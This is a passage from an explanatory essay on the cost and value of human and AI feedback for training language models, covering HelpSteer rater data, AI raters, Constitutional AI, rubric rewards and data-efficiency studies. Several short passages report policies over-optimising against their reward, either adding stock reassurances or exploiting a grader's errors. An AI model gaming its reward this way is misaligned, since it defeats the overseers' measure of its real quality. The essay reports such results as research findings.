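The filtering itself produces part of this increase. Suppose five raters choose between two answers by tossing a coin. At least three of them will always pick the same answer, so keeping the three closest ratings gives perfect agreement on random choices. NVIDIA's raters were not choosing at random, and when Wang and colleagues inspected early HelpSteer3 comments, the outliers tended to be mistaken. But the kappa of 0.89 after filtering measures agreement only among the ratings that were kept, so a new rater will be less reliable than it suggests.

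Having several raters judge the same pair of answers makes the verdict more reliable. If each rater is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of five is right about 90% of the time. That majority verdict carries about 0.5 bits of information, while five single ratings of different pairs carry about 0.9 bits in total, so by this measure it is better to give each rater a different pair. HelpSteer2 still used repeated ratings, because early experiments suggested that agreement between raters was crucial for training. Repetition also exposes careless raters, who are hard to detect if nobody else judges the same answers.

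Filtering out disagreements also removes evidence of genuine differences between users, such as whether they want `None` or an error for an empty list.

Comparisons can also show differences that scores don't. When two HelpSteer2 answers had the same helpfulness score, raters consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

### How HelpSteer3 collected comments and edits

For HelpSteer3, more than 7,000 people from over 80 countries wrote comments of two to ten sentences. Each rater saw two answers to the same request and could revise both comments before submitting them, which discouraged harsh verdicts on minor faults. Raters could search the web but could not use language models. Casper and colleagues say such rules are necessary because raters paid a fixed amount per example have a reason to cut corners, and some workers now pass their tasks to chatbots.

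Three to five people commented on each answer. The developers kept the three comments with the closest overall verdicts and dropped a task if even those three disagreed widely. The final data contains comments on 81,642 answers, and HelpSteer3-Preference contains 40,476 comparisons.

A separate group used the comments to edit the answers. NVIDIA left out answers that most commenters had called perfect, because there was nothing to fix, and answers that most had called unhelpful, because an editor would have had to start again. This stage produced 14,461 edited answers.

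Many early editors ignored the comments and changed whatever they thought needed changing. The researchers examined these disagreements and found that the commenters were right much more often. Wang and colleagues blame the incentives: an editor who accepts that an answer has a serious fault has to do more work, but a commenter who reports the fault does not. Rejected edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, probably because deleting text is easier than writing it. Good edits lengthened them by about 33 characters.

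For 3,274 general and science answers, the developers have both a rejected edit and a later, acceptable one. The main set of edits contains 6,044 answers in those subjects. The two sets may not overlap completely, but NVIDIA seems to have had to commission a large share of these edits twice.

The developers also removed comments that mentioned nothing to improve, or that the editor's summary of changes didn't address. This left an average of 2.3 of the three comments per edit.

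### When is a comment worth the time?

Let $c$ be the cost of one comment and $p$ the cost of one comparison. If quality control keeps a fraction $q_c$ of comments and $q_p$ of comparisons, a comment pays for itself only if it replaces more than

$$n = \frac{c / q_c}{p / q_p}$$

usable comparisons. Suppose a comparison takes one minute, a comment takes five, and quality control keeps the same fraction of both. With the same person doing either job, a comment has to save more than five comparisons. If quality control keeps 80% of comparisons but only 50% of comments, the threshold rises to eight.

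The answer changes when the rater is an expert. In this example, an ordinary rater earns $24 an hour and an expert earns $240:

| Who does the work | One comparison | One comment | Comparisons a comment must save |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary rater does both | 1 minute, $0.40 | 5 minutes, $2 | More than 5 |
| An ordinary rater compares, an expert comments | 1 minute, $0.40 | 5 minutes, $20 | More than 50 |
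| An expert does either, after 20 minutes of checking | 21 minutes, $84 | 25 minutes, $100 | More than 1.2 |

Experts' high wages make comments poor value if ordinary raters can do the comparisons. But if only an expert can judge the answers, both kinds of feedback are paid at the same wage. Most of the expert's time goes into understanding the answers, and writing down what is wrong with them adds little time. In 20 hours, an expert could make 57 comparisons or write 48 comments. If each comment is worth eight comparisons, the 48 comments are worth 384 comparisons.

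The hard part is estimating how many comparisons a comment replaces. In the earlier example with eight equally likely explanations for a user's choice, a clear comment could replace about 16 comparisons by a rater who is right 75% of the time. This assumes the training method uses all the information in the comment.

Written justifications cost extra to collect, and a model may learn almost nothing from them. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues asked raters to justify each comparison, then trained a language model to write the justification before naming the better answer. The model chose correctly on 88.1% of RewardBench, a standard test. A similar model trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0%, and an ordinary reward model that used the strength of each preference scored 92.7%.

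Comments may also help more on difficult tasks. Wang and colleagues trained one model to edit answers using comments and another to edit them without comments. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult requests, the model with comments scored 86.4 and the one without scored 84.5. On AlpacaEval, which has simpler questions, the model without comments scored higher, 67.4 to 64.4. The Arena Hard gap is close to the margin of error, but it makes sense that comments are more useful when an answer's faults are hard to find.

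### Effort and annoyance

One kind of feedback may be more tiring to give than another, even if both take the same time. In RLHF-Blender, Metz and colleagues argue that the quality of feedback depends on its type, the task, the stage of training, and the person's personality, knowledge and mental effort. They found few studies that compare different kinds of feedback from real people.

In one study, 20 participants used several input channels to guide a robot in a simulated kitchen and in a sorting task. They improved the robot's performance, but some kinds of feedback were less intuitive than others, and people could get frustrated when the robot ignored them. Another study, with 27 participants, tested how a learner should choose its questions. Choosing the question expected to remove the most uncertainty worked well.

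These small studies of robots don't show whether people would rather spend an hour comparing answers, editing them or explaining what is wrong. In the experiments with mushrooms and flights described earlier, questions about individual features did not significantly increase people's effort. But those questions had short answers, and commenting on a long program takes more effort.

### AI raters

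The most direct way to save human labour is to have a language model compare answers. A model can label thousands of pairs overnight, but the labels are only as accurate as the model. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, which labelled several widely used preference datasets, chose correctly on only 86.0% of RewardBench, well below the best reward models trained on human judgments. GPT-4 also favours its own answers and those of models trained to write like it.

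The order of the answers also biases AI raters more than human raters. Human raters for HelpSteer2-Preference chose the second answer 5.1 percentage points more often than the first. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which the position bias of GPT-4 and Claude ranged from 25% to 75%. Those models are old, and a developer can reduce this bias by asking for each judgment in both orders, which doubles the computation.

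Developers can also train an AI rater on human comparisons, but the rater may learn human biases along with human standards. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the English comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference. It scored a short correct answer higher than a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but this rate fell to 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer. For a reward model trained on the comparisons in other languages, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%, so the effect depends heavily on the training data.

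An AI rater that writes a critique before giving a score is more accurate than an ordinary reward model, but it takes more than 100 times as much computing. The same researchers compared the two designs on two tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The best ordinary reward models reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, and the best ones that wrote a critique first reached 84.2% and 75.1%. Averaging 32 critiques raised accuracy to 85.5% and 78.6%, but took 32 times as much computing as a single critique.

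Training costs differ by a similar factor. On all of HelpSteer3-Preference, the ordinary reward model took 30 hours to train on a machine with eight H100 chips, and the one that writes critiques took 3,264 hours. At $2 per chip per hour, that is about $480 and $52,000. The dataset contains at least 121,000 individual ratings, which would cost about $49,000 at the 40 cents assumed above. The computing for an AI rater can therefore cost as much as the human labels it learns from, although the real ratings probably cost more than this estimate because the conversations are long and raters had to justify each choice.

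AI raters can also write comments. Wang and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model criticise and edit its own answers. Its comments were four to five times as long as those of a model trained on human comments, and often included requests for more detail. Editing lengthened the answers from about 2,200 characters to 3,600, but their score on the Arena Hard benchmark fell slightly, from 85.0 to 84.6. When models trained on the human comments and edits were used instead, the score rose from 85.0 to 87.0.

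### Written principles

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces some human judgments with a list of written principles. In the first stage, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer according to one of the principles and revises it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the revisions. In the second stage, the model writes pairs of answers, and a language model chooses the answer in each pair that better follows a principle. The developer trains a reward model on these choices and uses it for reinforcement learning.

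Anthropic had a model judge harmfulness using written rules, so it didn't have to collect those judgments from people, and fewer people had to read disturbing text. People still compared responses for helpfulness. To change a rule, a developer can rewrite it and have the model relabel the pairs, while a company that relies on human raters has to brief them and pay for new labels.

The model must interpret each principle, and a mistake in its interpretation affects every label. For example, the principle "Choose the function that handles unusual input safely" does not distinguish between a function that returns 0 for an empty list and one that returns `None`. A single human rater might also choose the function that returns 0, but a group of raters would probably include someone who has worked with missing data.

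The policy can also over-optimise against the resulting reward. In Anthropic's first experiments, models trained for too long began adding stock reassurances to most answers to hostile prompts.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric is more specific than a general principle. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and a model judges whether an answer meets it ($g_k = 1$) or not ($g_k = 0$), the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

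For the averaging function, an expert might give 3 points for a correct average, 2 for returning `None` for an empty list, and 1 for not crashing. A function that returns 0 for an empty list earns 4 of the 6 points, for a score of 0.67. The expert writes the criteria once, and a model applies them to every attempt.

The saving is smaller when each prompt needs its own rubric. At ten minutes per rubric, writing rubrics for 10,000 prompts takes about 1,670 hours of expert time. General rubrics take less expert time, but the study of research reports described earlier showed that they can be nearly useless. A model can also write request-specific rubrics, though in that study they were slightly less accurate when the model had learned from another model's judgments instead of people's.

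Grading also takes compute throughout training. With eight attempts per prompt and ten criteria, the grader makes 80 judgments per prompt. DeepSeek-V4 uses the policy itself as the grader, which avoids running a second model, but an error in how the policy interprets a criterion may then affect both its answers and its grades. A rubric also gives no reward for anything its author forgot to include. If no criterion covers empty lists, a function that crashes on one can get full marks.

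### What an environment costs

Automatic checks cost very little to run compared with human raters, but someone has to build them. A programming task needs starting files, a description, tests and usually a working solution to show that the tests are fair. If this takes a programmer two hours at $100 an hour, each task costs $200 to build.

Running the environment costs money as well. DeepSeek put the computing for R1-Zero at $202,000, assuming $2 per chip per hour. Spread over about 5.3 million attempts, that is roughly 4 cents each, including the updates to the model. With a building cost of $B$ and $N$ attempts per task, the cost per attempt in dollars is

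$$\frac{B}{N} + 0.04$$

The total cost per attempt is 44 cents if a policy attempts a $200 task 500 times, and 8 cents if it attempts the task 5,000 times. Developers can't keep reusing the same tasks to lower the cost, because a policy learns almost nothing from a task it always solves. They need harder tasks, which take longer to write and may require more expensive experts.

Faulty tests raise the cost of each sound task. OpenAI's 2026 audit found faults in at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, even though professional programmers had already screened them. If 16% of tasks bought at $200 each are faulty, each sound one costs about $238, not counting the cost of finding the faulty ones.

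R1-Zero's attempts were also cheap to run because each was a single written answer. An agent that spends an hour repairing software needs a computer for that hour, as well as the chips that run the model. A physical robot needs its own hardware, and someone may have to reset the room after every attempt.

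## Can a model learn from less data when the feedback is richer?

"Less data" can mean fewer human labels, fewer rollouts or less training text, and reducing one doesn't necessarily reduce the others. If a user explains what is wrong with the averaging function, the developer may need fewer labels. But the policy may still have to generate thousands of functions during training, and it had to be trained on a very large amount of text before it could interpret the explanation.

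SDPO, which learns from error messages and successful attempts, matched GRPO with a quarter as many attempts. Neither method used human feedback. With DITTO, four human demonstrations worked better than 500 human comparisons. SDPO and DITTO both started from models pretrained in the usual way.

### Expert comments on a few of the rollouts

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) measured how much written comments can reduce the number of expert judgments needed on tasks that can't be checked automatically. Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment in an AI safety project. A stronger language model stood in for the human expert. It wrote a detailed critique of each story or plan it judged, then gave a score out of 100.

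The expert judged only some of the rollouts. A grader, which started as a copy of the same model as the policy, scored the rest. Training repeated three steps:

1. The policy trains on the grader's scores, with GRPO.
2. The expert comments on a sample of the policy's latest outputs.
3. The developer uses the comments to update the grader, and training continues.

The repetition guards against over-optimisation because a policy that has learned to exploit the grader's errors produces the outputs the grader most needs to be corrected on.

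For comparison, the researchers also had the expert score every rollout. This took roughly 150,000 scores for the stories, and it raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They report the other methods as a share of that gain:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{score with the method} - \text{starting score}}{\text{score with an expert judging everything} - \text{starting score}}$$

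A method that adds about 14 points to the stories' score has therefore recovered 35% of the gain.

| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Experiment plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Grader without expert comments | 8% | 39% |
| Comments used in the grader's prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on the comments | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

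In the main prompting method, the expert model read ten graded outputs and wrote a rubric for the grader. The researchers generated 20 rubrics for the stories this way and used the three that agreed most closely with the expert.

Writing the rubrics took very little of the expert's work, but choosing between them took 800 expert judgments, and each check for over-optimisation took another 100. Ten comments may be enough to improve a grader, but a developer needs many more judgments to find out whether it has improved. This limits how far any method can reduce labels on a task without an automatic check.

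Later rubrics brought little gain. Once the policy had trained against one rubric, changing the prompt no longer did much to correct the grader's judgment. For the experiment plans, rubrics did no better than the original grader, although that baseline also used the expert to decide when to stop training.

Fine-tuning the grader to reproduce the expert's whole critique, from the first remarks to the score, worked much better. This reduced the number of expert labels needed, but not the number of rollouts. For stories, the version that used the fewest labels started with 3,000 expert critiques and added 1,500 after every 500 training steps. The policy wrote 64 stories per step, or 32,000 in 500 steps, so the expert read about one in 21.

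Fine-tuning on too few critiques made the story grader agree less with the expert. It improved only with more critiques and several passes over them. Fresh comments also mattered. When Ye and Benton retrained the policy from the beginning, graders trained on two or three rounds of comments recovered the full gain, but a grader trained only on the starting model's stories did not. Behaviour cloning fails in a similar way in situations the teacher never demonstrated.

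### Was it the words or the scores?

The expert gave both a critique and a score, so the researchers tested each separately on the story task. They trained one grader to predict only the expert's score, using as much data as the version that had recovered the full gain. In every round, the policy over-optimised against this grader within 200 steps. New scores restored the grader's agreement with the expert, but the policy soon exploited new errors.

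In another test, the grader learned from the critiques without the scores and recovered about 80% of the gain, the same as a grader that received both. This would be convenient when human experts give the feedback, since they may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a story than to decide whether it deserves 61 or 64 out of 100.

The two tests are good evidence that the written critiques helped, but the score-only grader also produced a number directly, while the other graders wrote an assessment first. Graders that write before scoring tend to be more accurate anyway, and they use far more computing. Some of the difference may therefore come from the extra reasoning at grading time. A fairer test would let the score-only grader write its own assessment and train it to reach the expert's score.

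We can roughly estimate how much of a human expert's time these savings could represent. Reading a 1,000-word story takes about four minutes. Suppose scoring it takes one more minute and writing a critique takes five more.

| What the expert does | Number of stories | Expert time | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores every story | 150,000 | 12,500 hours | 100% |
| Comments on 3 times fewer | 50,000 | 7,500 hours | 100% |
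| Comments on 20 times fewer | 7,500 | 1,125 hours | About 80% |

Critiques save time here because the expert has to read the story either way. A critique takes 1.8 times as long as a score, so the total time falls if the model needs only a third as many stories. If reading took only a few seconds, critiques could take more time overall than scores, even with the same reduction in stories. Even 1,125 hours is more than half a working year for one person, and it covers only one kind of story.

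However, the expert was a model, and human experts would probably be less consistent. The model's scores for the same story typically varied by 4 or 5 points. It also judged the final results, so the experiment measures how highly the model rated the policy's output, which isn't quite the same as how well the policy learned to write. The researchers tested only two tasks and ran each method once or twice.

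The baseline used an expert's score for every rollout instead of the reward model that RLHF trains on choices between pairs. The experiment shows that comments can replace a much larger number of scores, but it doesn't show how many comparisons they would replace.

### Choosing better comparisons

Developers can also reduce the number of labels they need by asking for more informative comparisons. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Using only choices between two answers, their method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000.

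Their version of ordinary RLHF compared only answers from the starting model. The new method worked online. After every 64 choices, it updated both the reward model and the policy, so the next comparisons used the latest policy's answers.

Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. The researchers prevented this with a small change to the training signal. If the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ with probability $p$, the signal for $y$ is

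$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Without it, a prediction of 73% gives the better answer a signal of +0.23 and the other −0.23. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, for example, the signals become +0.28 and −0.18, so training promotes good answers slightly more than it suppresses bad ones.

The method also chose which answers to compare. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs. The reward model had 100 extra output layers, or heads, each with different random starting values. All of them learned from the same choices, so they tended to agree where the data settled the matter and to disagree where it didn't. The method then picked the pair whose predicted choice varied most from head to head:

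$$\max_{y,\, y'} \; \text{Var}_z\left[P_z(y \succ y' \mid x)\right]$$

Here $P_z$ is the prediction of head $z$. With four heads and some invented predictions, the choice for the averaging function might look like this:

| Pair | Predicted chance that the rater picks the first version | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Two `None` versions with different variable names | 50%, 51%, 49%, 50% | 0.00005 |
| The `None` version and one that crashes | 95%, 96%, 94%, 95% | 0.00005 |
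| The `None` version and one that returns 0 | 90%, 85%, 20%, 15% | 0.123 |

The rater's choice in the first pair is hard to predict only because the versions are equally good. All four heads give each version an even chance of being chosen, so either result would provide little information. In the last pair, two heads predict that the user will prefer `None` and two predict 0, so the user's choice will show which two are closer to the truth.

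Asghari and colleagues give a real example in which the prompt asks whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

The online method needed fewer labels but not necessarily fewer generated answers. It generated 32 answers per label, including a second batch used only to update the policy, so 20,000 labels involved about 640,000 answers. Ordinary RLHF generated about four answers per label, or about 800,000 for 200,000 labels.

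### How large is a thousandfold saving?

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need a million labels to match ordinary RLHF on a billion. They based this projection on a curve fitted to each method's results and extended beyond the data. A billion labels is 5,000 times the 200,000 in the experiment, so a small error in the curve could change the projection greatly.

Even a correct figure of this kind can mislead, because extra labels improve ordinary RLHF slowly. Suppose each doubling of the labels raises its win rate by one percentage point. A method that does 3.3 points better with the same labels then matches ordinary RLHF with ten times as many, and one that does 10 points better matches it with about a thousand times as many. The saving is real if a developer would otherwise have bought those labels, but few developers would buy a thousand times more labels to gain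 10 points.

The raters were also simulated. A reward model trained on real human feedback assigned each answer a reward, and the Bradley–Terry formula turned the difference between two answers' rewards into a choice. This reward model was much larger than the policy. The same simulator judged the final answers. Real raters get tired, disagree with one another and may find some of the pairs selected for comparison hard to judge. The simulated choices also followed exactly the formula that the learner's reward model assumed, which real choices don't.

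Asghari and colleagues' tenfold saving and Ye and Benton's figures have different baselines, so the method with the larger saving isn't necessarily better. Ye and Benton's baseline already used fresh judgments of the current policy's outputs, but Asghari and colleagues' did not, so some of the tenfold saving comes from collecting fresh comparisons, which earlier work had already found useful. The result still raises the standard for richer feedback, because a method that needs a tenth as many labels as ordinary RLHF may be no better than one that chooses its comparisons well.

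Choosing examples carefully doesn't always help. Ye and Benton tried asking for comments on stories the grader scored inconsistently, and on stories where it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method worked better than picking stories at random. Their prompts had room for only five to ten examples, which may be too few for the choice to matter. Inconsistent scores from one grader may also be mostly noise, whereas disagreement between 100 trained heads is a more direct sign of missing information.

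A developer could combine the two approaches by using the heads' disagreements to decide which answers people should comment on. Asghari and colleagues also suggest extending their method to richer feedback, such as having a person check a model's explanation of why one answer is better.

### Robots that learn from short remarks

One study found that written feedback can be quicker to give than a comparison. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) asked ten people to teach a robot arm to take a spoon from a hook without passing over a pan on the stove. Participants either chose between two recordings of the robot or watched one and typed a remark such as "move farther from the stove".

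To learn from a remark, the robot first needed to connect words with movements. The researchers collected pairs of recordings, along with sentences describing how the second recording in each pair differed from the first. They then trained two encoders, one to turn a recording into a list of numbers and one to do the same for a sentence. If the robot stays farther from the stove in the second recording, the difference between the two recordings' numbers should point in the same direction as the numbers for "move farther from the stove".

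Let $\phi$ stand for the recording that the person watched and $\psi$ for the remark. The robot can then represent an imagined, better attempt as

$$\phi_{\text{better}} = \phi + \psi$$

The remark gives the reward model at least two kinds of comparison. The person presumably prefers the imagined attempt to the one they watched. They probably also prefer it to the attempts that other remarks would have produced, because they could have said "move faster" but chose to mention the stove. Reward-rational choice uses the same kind of inference, treating the options a person passed over as evidence. One remark can therefore produce several comparisons without further human labels.

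Each participant answered 20 queries with each method. In a survey, they rated the language method 23.9% higher on average. They also took 11.3% less time per query with it, including typing, probably because they watched one recording instead of two. Nine of the ten found the language method time-efficient, while only one found comparisons time-efficient. But eight found comparisons convenient, compared with six for the language method.

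Every five queries, participants rated the movement that the robot currently ranked highest. Over the whole session, these ratings were significantly higher for the language method, though they fell between the fifth and tenth queries. The researchers suggest that the early ratings may have been too high by chance, because there were few participants, or that people were more lenient at first.

Counting only the 20 queries leaves out much of the data behind this result. Before the experiment with participants, the researchers had collected 321 recordings and 496 sentences, and they used a pretrained language model to encode sentences. The collected sentences covered the robot's speed, its distance from the pan and its success at picking up the spoon. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't learn from remarks about objects missing from this earlier data.

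An extended version of the study also chose which recording to show. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, picked the recording $q$ for which the person's remark $l$ should reveal the most about the reward:

$$\max_q \; \left[H(l \mid q) - \mathbb{E}_{r}\, H(l \mid q, r)\right]$$

$H$ is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier for raters' choices. The first term is large when the robot can't predict what the person will say. The second is small when the answer would be obvious to a person who knows what they want. A good query is therefore informative for the robot and easy for the person to answer.

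In simulations, the robot learned faster with these queries than with random ones. In a later study, another ten people rated the active queries 8.31% higher on average than random queries. But the simulations tested language feedback only against comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, and participants in the original study also judged random recordings. Comparisons might have done much better if the robot had actively chosen the pairs too.

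### A thousand comments on chat answers

In *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023) tested how much a chat model could improve from about a thousand human comments. Annotators at Amazon listed the good and bad points of 1,000 answers and rewrote each answer to fix the problems. A second annotator checked every record.

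The researchers fine-tuned an open model, Falcon-40B-Instruct, to produce both the critique and the revision, then used it to revise answers from other models. When it revised answers from the 2023 version of ChatGPT, GPT-4 preferred the revision to the original 56.6% of the time, and human judges preferred it 58.2% of the time. After five rounds of revision, GPT-4 preferred the result 65.9% of the time. The revisions didn't improve answers to coding and mathematics questions, which the training data didn't cover.

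The critiques themselves may have contributed little. The researchers also trained models on part of each record:

| Comparison of training data | Human judges | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer and revision, against revision alone | 58.5% | 68.8% |
| Original answer, critique and revision, against revision alone | 64.0% | 70.0% |
| Original answer, critique and revision, against original answer and revision | 54.0% | 56.9% |

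Each percentage is how often the judges preferred the first model of the pair. Most of the benefit came from seeing an answer next to its improved version. Adding the critique gave a 54% win rate with human judges on at most 486 prompts, a result that could be due to chance.

The improvement slowed after about 600 records and levelled off at about 800. Jin and colleagues conclude that models learn more easily from detailed critiques than from comparisons, but they didn't train a model on comparisons to test this. Each of their records also includes a complete rewritten answer, so a thousand records take far more human work than a thousand comparisons.

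### Improving the prompt instead of the model

Developers can also use comments to improve the instructions in a prompt, without changing the model's parameters. In GEPA, a method by Agrawal and colleagues, a language model uses written feedback on earlier attempts to propose better instructions. For the averaging function, it might add "Ask what the function should return for an empty list, or return `None`" to the prompt. A rewritten instruction applies immediately to every later request, so this approach can need far fewer rollouts than reinforcement learning, which changes the model in many small steps.

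Ye and Benton note that such methods can sometimes outperform training. In their own experiments, they gave one such method a few hundred to a few thousand expert judgments. It recovered a quarter of the possible gain for Haiku 4.5's experiment plans and none for Qwen3-8B's stories.

A prompt can help only if the model already has the necessary skill. For example, "Check for missing data" is a useful reminder to a model that knows how to check, but "Write with more originality" is much less useful to a model that can't yet write anything better than clichés. Haiku 4.5 may have gained more because it is the stronger of the two models, but the tasks also differed.

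### Do children learn from less because people respond to them?

Children learn to speak from far less language than models do. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir et al., 2025) estimates that a child has heard between 100 million and a billion words by the age of 13. Developers train the largest language models on around 10 trillion, 10,000 to 100,000 times more. Children also get feedback when their parents repeat, confirm, correct or simply react to what they say.

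If these responses explain the difference, models might need much less text with the right feedback. Researchers have begun to test this idea in the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on amounts of text closer to what children hear. *BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) announced a new track for models that learn by interacting with a teacher, who may adapt the material to the learner.

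Mayer Martins and colleagues used this setting to train a small model to tell stories. They pretrained it on a 90-million-word dataset for up to ten passes, saving copies along the way. They then used PPO to train the copies on continuing the same opening, "Once upon a time, in a faraway land". A larger language model scored each story from 0 to 3 separately for readability, coherence and creativity. The reward was the total of these scores, plus a bonus for length and minus a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model.

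After this practice, a copy that had read 90 million words scored higher on its stories than a copy that had read 500 million words but had no practice. The researchers therefore equate one million words of interaction with 410 million words of additional pretraining.

The saving is only in the text that the model received. During practice, each copy of the model wrote 331,200 stories, or about 20 million words. The million words of interaction are probably mostly the teacher's scores, since three scores per story come to 993,600. Practice also took 20 hours on one graphics processor, at least twice the computing needed for the full 900 million words of pretraining. To reach 331,200 stories by age 13, a child would have to tell 70 a day and get a score for each one.

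The setup of the comparison also favours practice, because the teacher that judged the results had also provided the scores used to train the practised copy. Pretraining on 410 million more words did little for one kind of story, which is unsurprising because pretraining teaches a model to predict all kinds of text. Practice barely changed general language ability. Accuracy at tracking objects and characters rose from 30.3% to 33.1%, but most other BabyLM tests showed no effect.

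The competition's own example of interactive learning used a form of correction, in which the model earned more reward when its continuation of a story resembled the teacher's. Mayer Martins and colleagues found that this model did slightly worse than one trained with ordinary pretraining on several tests, including grammar.

Neither experiment is much like the way people talk with children. The storytelling teacher gave three numbers without explaining them, and never changed its approach as the model improved. In the terms used for human feedback, this is repeated scoring rather than interactive teaching. Its success shows that many easily produced scores can improve a particular skill, but it doesn't show whether a teacher's explanations could replace large amounts of text.

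Children can also see and touch what people are talking about, and they want things that language helps them get. A child who hears "cup" while reaching for one learns something the word alone doesn't provide. The kind of language children hear seems a less likely explanation, given the finding stated in the title of a study cited in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025), *Child-directed language does not consistently boost syntax learning in language models*.

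### What pretraining contributes

A comment can be brief because the reader already knows a lot. The four-word comment "Return `None` for those" is enough for a model that knows Python. A model that had never seen Python would need to learn what `None` is, what a function returns and how to check for an empty list, and the comment would teach it very little of this.

Most studies that report large savings therefore count only the data they added:

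| Study | What the method saved | What it still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hübotter and colleagues (SDPO) | Rollouts, by a factor of 4 | A model that can interpret feedback |
| Ye and Benton | Expert labels, by a factor of 3 to 20 with fine-tuning | Thousands of critiques, and a grader that already partly agreed with the expert |
| Asghari and colleagues | Simulated human labels, by a factor of 10 | A fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter model and hundreds of thousands of answers |
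| Yang and colleagues | 11.3% of the time per label | A pretrained language model and 321 earlier recordings |
| Mayer Martins and colleagues | 410 million words of text, for one skill | 331,200 practice stories and at least 20 million words of pretraining |

Several experiments show how much the starting model matters. Jin and colleagues trained three models on the same 800 records. The models' revisions beat the original answers 65.0% of the time for the model with 6 billion parameters, 74.7% for the one with 20 billion and 81.6% for the one with 40 billion. These models differed in more than size, but a second test kept the pretrained model and the comments the same and varied the earlier instruction training. Revisions from the version with more and better instruction training won 63.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the other.

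Expert comments can also add less when the starting model is stronger. Without them, Ye and Benton's original grader recovered 39% of the gain for Haiku 4.5 and 8% for Qwen3-8B. Rubrics helped only Qwen3-8B. The two models were tested on different tasks, so the differences may not be due to the models alone, but Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit guidance on how to grade.

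The cost of pretraining doesn't weaken the case for comments at a company that trains chat models, because the company has already pretrained the model and can use it for thousands of tasks. Each new task adds the cost of the expert's time, so a method that cuts this time by a factor of ten is useful however much text the model was pretrained on.

Pretraining matters for the comparison with children. In the storytelling experiment, a copy pretrained on 20 million words gained almost nothing from practice except longer stories. Mayer Martins and colleagues estimate that a model needs between 20 and 50 million words before this kind of feedback helps. At the lower estimate of what children hear, a child takes more than two and a half years to hear 20 million words, and parents' responses affect what children say well before that age. Scores and comments couldn't replace the early part of pretraining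 in this experiment, though they might still replace some of the later part.
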